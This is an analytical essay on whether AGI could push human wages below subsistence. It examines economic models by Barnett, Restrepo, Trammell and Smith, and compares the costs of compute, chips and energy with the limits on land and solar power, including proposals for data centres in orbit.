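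That may well be right over 30,000 years, but the argument would still hold if progress continued until the year 5000. So Barnett's guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years must rest mainly on the nearer bottleneck, in which AGI multiplies faster than factories and infrastructure. That guess and his 2 in 3 for the next 100 years both allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. Calculating such odds from the model would require values for *c*, the growth of each input and the pace of invention.

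### Wages tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from compute instead of land. In his model, AGI means that a machine can do any job if it has enough compute. An hour of human work therefore saves the compute that a machine would have needed, and competition drives the worker's wage toward the value of that compute. If reproducing an hour of a nurse's work takes five units of compute and a unit costs $4, the nurse earns $20 for that hour, because an employer who had to pay more would use the machine instead.

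Restrepo expects that people alone may still do some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality. But they would keep these jobs only because their wages were too low to make machines worth using, so the cost of compute would limit their pay too. As compute grows without limit and the population doesn't, labour's share of income tends toward zero.

If the price of compute halved every two years, the nurse's $20 would become 63 cents in ten years. In Restrepo's model, this alone wouldn't make her poorer, because machines also make the things she buys, so those get cheaper at the same rate. If every job comes to need half as much compute, the nurse's work saves half as much compute, but each unit produces twice as much, so her work is worth as much as before. She becomes poorer if the compute needed for nursing falls faster than the compute needed for other work. Her wage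 can drop suddenly if the last obstacle to automating her job was inadequate software rather than a shortage of compute.

Restrepo proves that average pay would end up no lower than in an economy without AGI. If it were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people did before AGI, and produce more than they did alongside the machines.

Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would still need land and energy, and would have to pay as much for them as the AI economy would. Restrepo concedes that his logic "breaks down" in this case, although he expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They cite the scarcity of materials, space and energy, and also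 point out that the proof starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already use a good deal of automation, and it's unclear whether they would gain from more.

The effect on subsistence depends on the price of food. If the nurse's pay fell to a thirty-second of its former level and the price of food only halved, she could buy a sixteenth as much food as before.

Restrepo's compute can also include the energy that machines run on. If energy were the only scarce part of it, a worker's hourly wage would buy the energy a machine needs to do the work she does in an hour. In the desk jobs that Zeinali and colleagues tested, GLM 5.2 used about a sixth of the energy in a worker's food, so her wage would buy about a sixth of her food. If the machine needed twice the energy in her food, her wage would buy twice the food she needs.

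Without AGI, wages eventually stop falling because hungry people die or have fewer children, which makes workers scarcer. Barnett points out that this doesn't protect people once machines can replace them. The number of machines can keep growing as long as their work pays for their upkeep, and if a machine needs less than a person does, the wage can settle at a level that covers the machine's upkeep but is too low for people to live on.

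For now, most of the machine's cost is hardware. Renting that hardware for GLM 5.2's tasks cost about $1.17 per hour of expert time saved. If wages for such work fell to that level, a full-time job would pay about $2,300 a year, enough for flour and beans but not for rent in most American cities.

It is unclear how quickly the hardware cost will fall. Thompson and colleagues cite figures in which the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms partly make up for this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

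### When more machines raise wages

Economists disagree about how often full automation would lower wages. Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, finds that it reliably does so only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people and the economy has decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output.

Suppose output equals the number of robots plus the number of people. Each person adds one unit of output however many robots there are, so the wage stays the same. Now suppose output is the square root of that sum, perhaps because everyone shares the same land. If the total number of workers, human and robot, grows from 100 to 10,000, one more worker adds only a tenth as much as before, and the wage falls. If returns are constant but people and robots do even slightly different things, more robots make each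 person more productive and wages rise. If returns are decreasing and robots are imperfect substitutes for people, wages could rise or fall.

Trammell applies this to the common worry that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that if returns are constant, the kilowatt-hour has become as productive as the person, so the power plant's owner can sell it at a high price and the person's wage needn't fall. However, people who need to buy electricity are worse off if their pay hasn't risen with its price.

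He also thinks that decreasing returns are weak now, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. He limits this judgement to economies "not too far from current margins", and an economy with a thousand times as many workers is very far from those margins. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions are almost exactly his own. Barnett considers them fairly plausible, so the two disagree mainly about how likely the conditions are.

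Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. In one of Trammell's examples, investors can put money into robots or into equipment that people and robots both use. If robots get cheaper and equipment doesn't, investors buy more robots, and each worker has less equipment to work with. When equipment earns a third of income, a fall in the price of robots to a thousandth of its earlier level lowers the wage to a tenth of what it was. In another example, fully automated businesses become so profitable that investors take nearly all their capital out of businesses that employ people. Wages then fall toward zero unless the technology that helps people improves quickly enough.

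In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) are more pessimistic. In their model, wages collapse once machines can do every task, and scarce resources that can't be reproduced may make the fall worse. Trammell accepts that wages could end up low but disputes their calculation of how low. Korinek and Suh adjusted a formula to fit today's economy, then moved it toward perfect substitution while keeping one of its two parameters fixed. Trammell shows that fixing a different quantity gives a different final wage, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for their choice.

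*What about the horses* disputes the assumption that AI would be a perfect substitute for human labour, which would require one AI to be worth the same number of people in every job. An AI that could replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute. Graduates and non-graduates aren't perfect substitutes for each other today either. Labour economists put the elasticity of substitution between them at just under 2, whereas between perfect substitutes it is infinite. The post concludes that more AI would raise what each person can produce, but that wages might still fall if the things people make became cheap enough.

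However, AI can undercut people without being a perfect substitute. If an AI that uses 10 watts can replace two economists and anyone can make another copy, no employer will pay an economist more than the price of 5 watts, however much better the AI is at programming. One commenter on the post says it takes roughly 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, but about 20 minutes to produce an AI. Imperfect substitution protects wages only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the number of copies.

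### Who would buy what the machines make

Another critic on LessWrong found Barnett's whole picture hard to believe. The critic asked who the customers would be, and where profits would come from, if AI did all the work and most people couldn't pay for anything. The critic expected the economy to reach some balance long before that point, and thought that any model in which the most productive technology in history leads to mass starvation must have a flaw. Power looms and trains also replaced workers, and wages rose. The critic saw AI as capital like those machines and expected it to take over unevenly, with licensed professions such as medicine holding out for a long time.

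Unlike the looms, however, AGI as Barnett defines it doesn't need people to run it. The customers would be whoever still has wealth, and his model roughly indicates how much they could spend. If labour and capital grow 1,000-fold and the fixed resource earns 10% of income, output rises about 500-fold while the wage halves. Human wages then make up only 0.06% of all income, and nearly everything else goes to the owners of machines, factories, land and energy.

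The same numbers support the critic on another point. Such an economy could raise everyone's pay back to its old level by giving up another 0.06% of its output, so even if people went hungry, those who owned the rest could afford to feed them.

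## Comparative advantage and the limits on computing power

Machine workers can push wages down as far as Barnett fears only if their numbers can grow almost without limit. Noah Smith thinks a constraint such as limited computing power might prevent that. If the constraint applies to AI but not to people, he argues, people could keep well-paid jobs even when AI is better at all of them.

### The doctor and the engineer

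In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith imagines a unit of compute that an AI can use for an hour to see a patient, producing $1,000 of value, or to do electrical engineering, producing $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour with a patient. The AI is the better doctor, but using it to see the patient means giving up an hour of engineering, for a net loss of $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If they swapped jobs, they would produce $1,000 plus the value of the doctor's engineering, which Smith assumes is small. Economics textbooks use the same reasoning to explain why a boss hires a secretary who types more slowly than he does.

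Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, which keeps raising the opportunity cost of using AI as a doctor. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

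But the price of an AI's hour also depends on the cost of supplying another. Suppose anyone can add a unit of compute for $1 an hour. Firms will keep adding units as long as an hour of AI engineering sells for more than that, which drives its price down to about $1. They will also offer AI doctoring at $1 an hour, without taking any AI away from engineering. Like the translator in the earlier example, the human doctor can then charge no more than a fifth of the price of a machine-hour, or 20 cents. For her to earn $10 an hour, compute would have to cost at least $50 an hour.

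### A limit that applies only to AI

Smith's essay states this condition, though he complains that many readers missed it. A shortage of compute limits only AI, but people need energy too. If energy were the only limit on making more AI, Smith writes, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense.

The textbook example assumes that the secretary is alive whether or not he types, so his hours would otherwise go to waste. Once energy is the limit, keeping him alive has an opportunity cost, because the same energy could run a machine. A human doctor's food comes to about 0.44 kilowatt-hours for each hour she works. If Smith's AI doctor used the same amount, feeding the human doctor would mean giving up $1,000 of care to get $200. The AI's owner could then outbid her for the energy, regardless of her comparative advantage.

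The blog post *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that people probably also use other valuable inputs less efficiently than AI would, and that dealing with people adds costs. For example, a human doctor needs a consulting room. If an AI could produce five times as much care in that room, the AI's owner could afford a higher rent than the doctor could. This weakens the protection Smith describes even while chips are scarce, though less so for jobs that need little besides the worker.

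In the original essay, Smith thought governments would probably step in if AI used up the energy people needed, but might not have to, because turning energy into compute is difficult and expensive. When he reposted it in 2026, he put more weight on the law, listing restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use alongside limits on compute. He says the essay can be read as a case for such restrictions, though perhaps not for the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. A legal limit on data centres' energy would have the same effect as a shortage of chips. The owners of AI would have a limited amount of computing power to divide among its uses, and would leave the least valuable work to people. The limit would not apply to the energy people use for food and heating.

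### What electricity adds to the cost of compute

Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt (a billion watts) of Nvidia's GB200 systems costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the price of the hardware spread over its lifetime. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to energy use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would then use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $590 million, or 7% of the total. If the chips and servers last only three years, annual costs rise to $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. If they last seven years, its share is about 8%.

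The share is similar for a single chip. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at Epoch AI's electricity price. For newer chips, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts each, which costs 17 cents an hour.

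Customers pay more than the chips cost to run, so electricity is a smaller share of the rent than of the running cost. One-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. The newer B200 cost $3.68 in April, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 in November for a group of recent chips, up from $2.12 two years earlier, although the chips and providers in the sample changed over that time.

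| Chip | Dollars per hour | Electricity per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, cost to the owner | $1.40 | 12 cents | 8% |
| H100, one-year rental | $2.35 | 12 cents | 5% |
| B200, rental index | $3.68 | about 17 cents | 5% |
| Recent chips, advertised rental | $5.45 | about 17 cents | 3% |

These figures support Smith's view that energy isn't what limits AI now. If electricity were free, Epoch AI's data centre would cost only 7% less to own and run.

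The same figures suggest that AI companies could compete well for power if it became scarce. A tenfold rise in the price of electricity would raise the data centre's total costs by only about 60%. Patel knows of companies that have paid as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s on two- to three-year contracts. At that rent, the chip's owner could pay about 80 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly ten times Epoch AI's price, and still cover the other costs. Most households would have to cut back on electricity long before its price rose that high.

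Electricity would become the main cost only if hardware became much cheaper. If everything except electricity cost a tenth as much, electricity's share of the total would rise from 7% to 43%. But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of chips rises by about 40% a year, which cuts the energy per computation by 29%. At a constant electricity price, hardware costs per computation would therefore have to fall by more than 29% a year for electricity's share to grow.

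### Are chips or power connections scarcer?

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Patel says many people had expected the rent to fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027, as newer chips did more work per dollar. Patel's explanation for the rise is close to Smith's. When companies can't get enough new chips, the rent of an old one depends on what it can produce, and better AI models have made an H100 more productive than it was three years ago.

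But rents alone can't show that chips are the scarce part. A rented H100 chip is already installed and powered, so a shortage of buildings connected to power would also raise its rent.

Component prices are better evidence, and they point to a shortage of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, a common type of server memory, were on course to reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) cites a rise of 93% to 98% in a single quarter for memory of this general kind. It also cites a warning from the manufacturer SK Hynix that the shortage could last until 2030, since new factories take years to build. Some of the increase may come from hoarding. SemiAnalysis describes companies rushing to secure more hardware as prices rise, which pushes prices up further.

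Dylan Patel expects chip manufacturing to remain the main limit on computing power, according to notes by Kandek (2026), *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*. He thinks the long-run bottleneck is the supply of the Dutch company ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. The notes give American data centres' capacity as 75 gigawatts, with about 20 more to be added in 2026. These figures are second-hand, but if capacity can grow by about a quarter in a year, the country doesn't seem to be running out of power.

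Others think power is the tighter limit. The Week's *Data centers* reports shortages of gas turbines and workers, slow permits and local opposition. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term. Oracle warned that it might delay or cancel a project in New Mexico after regulators blocked the pipeline meant to supply the project with gas. If such delays continue, companies could end up with more chips than they can power. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that the chip shortage should ease by late 2027 or early 2028, while a lack of power could halt new construction by 2030.

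TechRadar's claim that demand is ten times supply appears to be a misreading. Its figures show that data-centre demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the American grid by 2%, so demand has grown about ten times as fast as the grid. Data centres still accounted for only 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Applications for new connections also exaggerate demand, because developers won't build everything they apply for. According to Forss, applications in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, which is more than twice the country's peak demand.

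Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. According to Epoch AI, running all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold worldwide as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. That's less than 1% of the world's average electricity output. The main shortages for data centres are of transmission lines, turbines and permits. Waiting for a grid connection can delay a data centre for years without making energy scarce for anyone else.

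### Why today's bottleneck may not last

*The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's blog post, describes shortages moving from AI chips in 2023 to memory in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, and hard disks and data-centre buildings in 2026. High prices encourage companies to make more of whatever is scarce, and then something else runs short. Chip factories and power lines take longer to build than disks, but people can build more of them too. AGI would make building them easier, since by definition it can do the construction work.

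Smith's evidence for a lasting limit on compute is Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little in that time, so he concludes that something other than energy must be making compute expensive. But each new factory also produces far more computing power, and computing has become enormously cheaper over the decades even as factories have become more expensive. Rock's Law may explain why so few companies make advanced chips, but it doesn't show that the supply of compute will stop growing.

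That supply has grown very fast so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since August 2024 the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten months. A shortage of chips could still protect wages for a long time if demand grew even faster. If limits on the supply of ASML's machines held back AI for 20 years, that protection would last for half of a person's career. But the argument about subsistence concerns what happens after companies have built the factories, and rental prices and waiting lists for power are weak evidence about that period.

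### Byrnes's trilemma

Whether people keep well-paid work depends on whether demand for AI's work can grow faster than the supply of AI. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes (2025) uses the example of the price of the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots that make up an AGI worker to show that two familiar economic principles lead to opposite conclusions.

The first principle is that there is no fixed amount of work to be done. When a population grows, people find new things to do, and wages recover. If this also applies to AGI, there will be valuable work for it however much AGI there is, so its price will stay high, and people can earn a good living alongside it. The second principle is that when demand for a manufactured good grows, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so in the long run its price falls. If AGI is a manufactured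 good, its price will fall too, and wages for the same work will fall with it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested imagining an H100 that could do the work of someone who produces at least $100,000 of value a year, or about $50 per working hour. The chip costs $1.40 an hour. The first principle implies that its rent should rise toward $50, and the second that manufacturers should keep making chips until the rent falls toward $1.40. If the chip and the person are equally good at the job, the person's hourly pay will be about the same as the chip's rent.

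Byrnes thinks both forces would operate at once. Companies would rush to make more AGI whenever its price was high, and AGI would rush to find profitable new work whenever the price was low. With supply and demand both growing this quickly, the economy could more than double every year. That contradicts a third principle, also based on a long record, that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast. Byrnes concludes that nobody can consistently accept all three principles. An economist who rules out such growth has to explain whether manufacturing AGI or discovering new work would be slow, and the answer would greatly affect wages.

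Byrnes doesn't say in the post which would win, but he guesses that AGI would probably cost well under 10 cents an hour at 2025 prices. To cost that little at the H100's price of $1.40 an hour, it would have to run on less than a fourteenth of a chip. This is possible on some of the lower estimates of how much computation a brain does, but nobody has shown it.

One commenter pointed out that prices are high or low only in relation to other prices. Wages measured in computing power could collapse while manufactured goods became cheaper even faster, and people would then live well. This would help people buy clothes and gadgets, but it would help less with food if land and energy had become scarce. Another commenter imagined an economy with 100 AIs for every person and 1% unemployment, in which all the unemployed are people. The first principle could hold in such an economy, since nearly all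 workers, human and machine, would have work.

In reply to a comment, Byrnes wrote that supply and demand would both keep growing rapidly until solar cells and factories covered the Earth. At that point, companies couldn't easily make more AGI, so its price could rise again and raise wages too. But much of that price would be the price of energy, which people also have to buy. Whether people could live on their wages would depend on whether they or the machines needed less energy for the same work.

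### Trade without a living

In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked whether comparative advantage would protect human workers. Korinek answered that it shows only that both sides can gain from trade, not that either can make a living from it. By comparative advantage, the doctor in Smith's example should see patients whether she can charge $200 an hour or 20 cents, but she couldn't live on 20 cents an hour.

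Korinek also applied this argument to countries. Poor countries have a comparative advantage in labour, so if machines replace labour, their exports lose value relative to their imports. Their governments would also find it hard to compensate workers. A rich country could tax the owners of its AI companies, but a country without such companies would depend on the generosity of other countries.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* uses more than comparative advantage to defend human wages. Because he considers AI and people imperfect substitutes, he expects an additional person to free some AIs to specialise in what they do best. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, which is why farmers still earn a living although food has become much cheaper. He also expects the people who own AI to spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make. Google, for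 example, saves its users a great deal of time, but they spend the money this earns them more on restaurants and health care than on Google. In his worst case, which he considers possible but unlikely, fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence take many jobs but add little to invention or incomes.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disputed the point about specialisation. He argued that an additional person frees up AIs only if the number of AIs is limited. If it isn't, a company can make and run another AI for less than it would cost to keep the person alive, and the AI will do the job better. He asked Tabarrok to imagine swarms of tiny robots that could take human form, outdo people at everything and run on less than 100 watts. People would then have nothing to specialise in, and better tools would help the robots at least as much as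 they helped people. He accepted that some people could still live on what they own, or sell services that customers want from a human or that the law reserves for humans.

At 2026 prices, a company couldn't make the exchange that Kokotajlo describes. The energy in a person's daily food, 2.4 kilowatt-hours, would cost about 20 cents as electricity at Epoch AI's price, enough to rent an H100 for five minutes. Even $5 a day for food would rent one for only about two hours. Kokotajlo was writing about future AI that costs much less to make and run, and his argument holds only if hardware prices and AI's energy use both fall a long way.

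## How scarce energy and land could become

If hardware did become that cheap, machines could multiply until they ran short of energy or of land to collect it on. The Sun supplies thousands of times more energy than people use, so a shortage may be a long way off. Its timing depends mostly on how fast machines multiply.

### A million watts each

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman puts human energy use at around 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% to 10% of that sunlight would yield at least 10¹⁶ watts, or more than a million watts for each of 8 billion people. If machines were as energy-efficient as biology, each person's share could run 50,000 AI systems that each match a human brain and use 20 watts, or 10,000 human-sized robots that each use 100 watts. A person's food needs only 100 watts of that share.

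We can't tell from that average who would get the energy, and collecting it would take a very large area. Averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth's surface. Today's panels turn roughly a fifth of that into electricity, so producing 10¹⁶ watts would take about 270 million square kilometres of panels, nearly twice the Earth's land area. Shulman envisions panels with efficiencies of 40% or 50%, but even those would cover about four-fifths of the land.

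He expects machines to use places where few people live. Most sunlight falls on the oceans, which nobody farms, and solar panels could float there. If people preferred to keep the oceans empty, industry could move into space, where he estimates that about 2 billion times as much energy is available as on Earth. The Sahara alone, covered edge to edge with today's solar panels, would produce about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, more than 20 times what humanity uses now.

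### How long growth could continue

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That's an average of 55 gigawatts, or 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts. Reaching 10¹⁶ watts would take between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take under 20 years, and at one every three years, over 50.

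| Growth in data centres' electricity use | Doubling time | Time to reach 10¹⁶ watts |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, IEA projection to 2030 | 5.1 years | 90 years |
| All data centres, observed in 2025 (17%) | 4.4 years | 77 years |
| AI-focused data centres, IEA projection to 2030 | 3.2 years | 55 years |
| AI-focused data centres, observed in 2025 (50%) | 1.7 years | 30 years |
| One doubling a year, hypothetical | 1 year | 17 years |
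| Shulman's conjecture | 1 month | 1.5 years |

The rows for AI-focused data centres apply the growth rates of those sites to the consumption of all data centres. If AI-focused sites use a quarter of the total, they would need two more doublings than the rows include. Data centres as a whole have grown much more slowly than the largest single sites, which Epoch AI found have recently doubled their power capacity in less than a year.

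Shulman's one-month doubling is a guess about an economy in which robots build everything. He starts from the time a solar panel takes to produce as much energy as its manufacture used, which is already about two-thirds of a year for the best panels in equatorial deserts. Panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he expects technology to cut that energy recovery time by another factor of ten or so. He accepts that very fast growth makes this harder, because a new factory would have to recover its energy in one year rather than in five or ten.

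The payback time is a weak guide to how fast an economy can grow. It includes energy but not the time needed to dig mines, ship materials or move a factory's worth of robots into place. It would also equal the doubling time only if all the electricity from the panels went into making more panels, leaving none for AI. Shulman points out that fast copying is physically possible, since some cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated organisms take longer to reproduce than simple ones. Shulman answered that this is largely because they have to find food, and that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow bigger than adult wild chickens in six weeks. However, nobody has yet built an industry that copies itself without human workers, and such an industry would need chip factories, which animals don't need to reproduce.

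Whatever the doubling time, scarcity would come late in the growth and then quickly. Data centres would need eight or nine doublings to use as much energy as humanity uses now, and 13 to use as much as solar panels covering the Sahara could supply. One doubling before the limit, half of the 10¹⁶ watts would still be unused. Cheap energy in 2050 would therefore be poor evidence that energy will be cheap in 2080, although the price of land might rise earlier if investors expected the shortage.

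### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Shulman thinks this heat would limit nuclear power on Earth, because with too many reactors "eventually the oceans would boil".

Serious trouble would begin long before that. If reactors released 10¹⁵ watts of heat, 50 times humanity's current energy use, they would add about 2 watts for each square metre of the planet. That is roughly half the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.5°C. At 10¹⁶ watts, the warming might be around 15°C. Data centres running entirely on nuclear power would reach 10¹⁵ watts after 14 doublings. Today's energy use produces only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which warms the planet far less than the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

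Solar power largely avoids the problem. As Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, solar panels and wind turbines redirect energy that was already reaching the Earth, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear fission add new heat. But panels avoid the problem fully only where the surface is already dark, as the ocean is. Desert sand reflects about a third of sunlight and panels reflect much less, so covering bright sand with panels would add about as much heat as the panels produced in electricity.

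### What the 2026 energy models assume

Two modelling papers from 2026 predict that humanity will reach physical limits within a lifetime or much sooner. Both predictions follow from the numbers the modellers started with.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if energy demand grows by 15% a year, it will equal all the sunlight striking the Earth in about 60 years. They calculate the number of years as *k* / *r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's demand. Sunlight is about 8,600 times today's demand of 633 exajoules a year, so *k* is about 9.1, and dividing by 0.15 gives 61 years. At 3% growth, demand would take 300 years to reach the same limit. A limit ten times as high would add only 15 years at 15% growth. The result therefore depends mainly on the growth rate, which is an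 unexplained input to the model.

Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of data centres, apparently counting all data centres as AI, and apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres account for only about 0.3% of that energy. Total energy demand grew by about 1.3% in 2025, judging by Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), which reports that electricity demand grew by 3%, about 2.3 times as fast. If only data centres grow by 15% a year, starting from their 2025 energy use, they reach the sunlight limit in 100 years instead of 61. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which AI's demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%, and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

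Their limit for waste heat, the point at which the Earth's surface reaches 100°C, is too generous. Reaching it takes 67 years at 15% growth. If all energy use grew that fast and none of the energy came from sunlight, use would reach 10¹⁵ watts in 26 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that high electricity prices could make AI less profitable and slow its growth. But the growth rates in their model don't respond to prices, so the model can't show who would go without energy in a shortage. They call collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step". One of them works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that wants to put data centres in orbit.

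*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, by Zhu and Zhu (2026), estimates that the world will reach a critical temperature in 6.5 years. The calculation assumes that the world is 0.3°C below that temperature and that warming it by that much takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules, then divides this by the 2.19 × 10²² or so joules a year that the Earth currently absorbs beyond what it gives off. That imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and the heat from all the world's data centres amounts to less than a ten-thousandth of it. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat minor today, but warn that runaway AI growth could cut the time to four or five years. To cut it to five years through heat alone, AI would have to release an average of about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts over that period, ten times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

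### How quickly supply can grow

Over the next decade or two, the speed of construction matters more than physical limits. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises, investors build more power plants, and the price falls back toward the cost of new supply. How long people pay the high price depends on how long the plants take to build and how much demand grows in the meantime. If a plant takes five years to build and data centres' demand for electricity grows 17% a year, they will need 2.2 times as much by the time it opens. If their demand doubles every year, they will need 32 times as much. Very fast growth could therefore cause a severe shortage even though the planet has plenty of energy.

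Builders can put up a solar farm in about a year and a gas plant in two or three. Chinese companies build nuclear reactors in five to seven years, but the French reactor at Flamanville took 17. Permits and grid connections add to these times. American power projects that opened in recent years had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier.

Some developers in the United States are trying to avoid that wait by building gas generators next to their data centres. The IEA expects such generators to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in America, but only about a fifth of the planned projects have begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid as backup needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so building generators on site may not be faster. Few small nuclear reactors exist yet, but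 data-centre operators have also made conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of them, up from 25 gigawatts about a year earlier, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026).

Solar power can expand fastest. The price of panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. Battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to little more than $100 in 2025, which makes it much cheaper to use solar power at night. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of panels in 2024. Even if those panels average only an eighth of their rated power, they produce 75 gigawatts, more than all data centres used in 2025.

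The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, only about 3% of the world's electricity. It also looked at share prices and found that investors expect AI to benefit makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, but not to lift the energy industry as a whole. AI's effect can be much larger in a single country. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, data centres caused about half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, and in some places they have already affected what households pay.

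Wiblin doubted that countries would allow construction on the scale Shulman imagines, which could mean thousands of nuclear plants every couple of months. Shulman replied that some country would. He thinks that if the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by permitting what America forbids, it would, and others would follow for fear of falling behind. Regulators did hold back nuclear power, but it never offered anyone gains that large. If he is right, permit restrictions are less likely to cause a lasting shortage, but machines are more likely to eventually reach the limits of land.

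### Data centres in orbit

Machines would have less reason to bid for land if they could collect their energy in space. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying computers. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised a first launch in late 2027 and a larger rollout in 2028. Google and the startup Starcloud have each run an AI chip on a satellite. Blue Origin is waiting for FCC approval.

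The licence's deadlines are much later than Musk's. SpaceX must have its first working satellite in orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). SpaceX's existing network has just over 11,000 satellites. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that Amazon's competing satellite business suggested that launching a million could take centuries.

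A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, but it is expensive to launch and can lose heat only by radiating it. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a megawatt of computing would need about 5,600 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. At about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite could match the cost of infrastructure on the ground only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $3,400 per kilogram. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) likewise concludes that data centres in space are technically feasible but can't yet compete on cost.

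Even the complete network would change little at first. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, an illustrative figure from Turyshev, a million of them would supply 100 gigawatts, less than twice what data centres on Earth use now.

Over a longer period, the cost of going to space would limit what machines' owners would pay for land. At a launch price of $3,400 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of computing costs about $136,000, roughly $100,000 more than Turyshev's benchmarks for infrastructure on the ground. An acre of solar farm in the American Midwest produces about 40 kilowatts on average. A company short of land would therefore pay up to about $4 million for an acre before orbit became cheaper, while the average acre of American cropland sells for less than $6,000.

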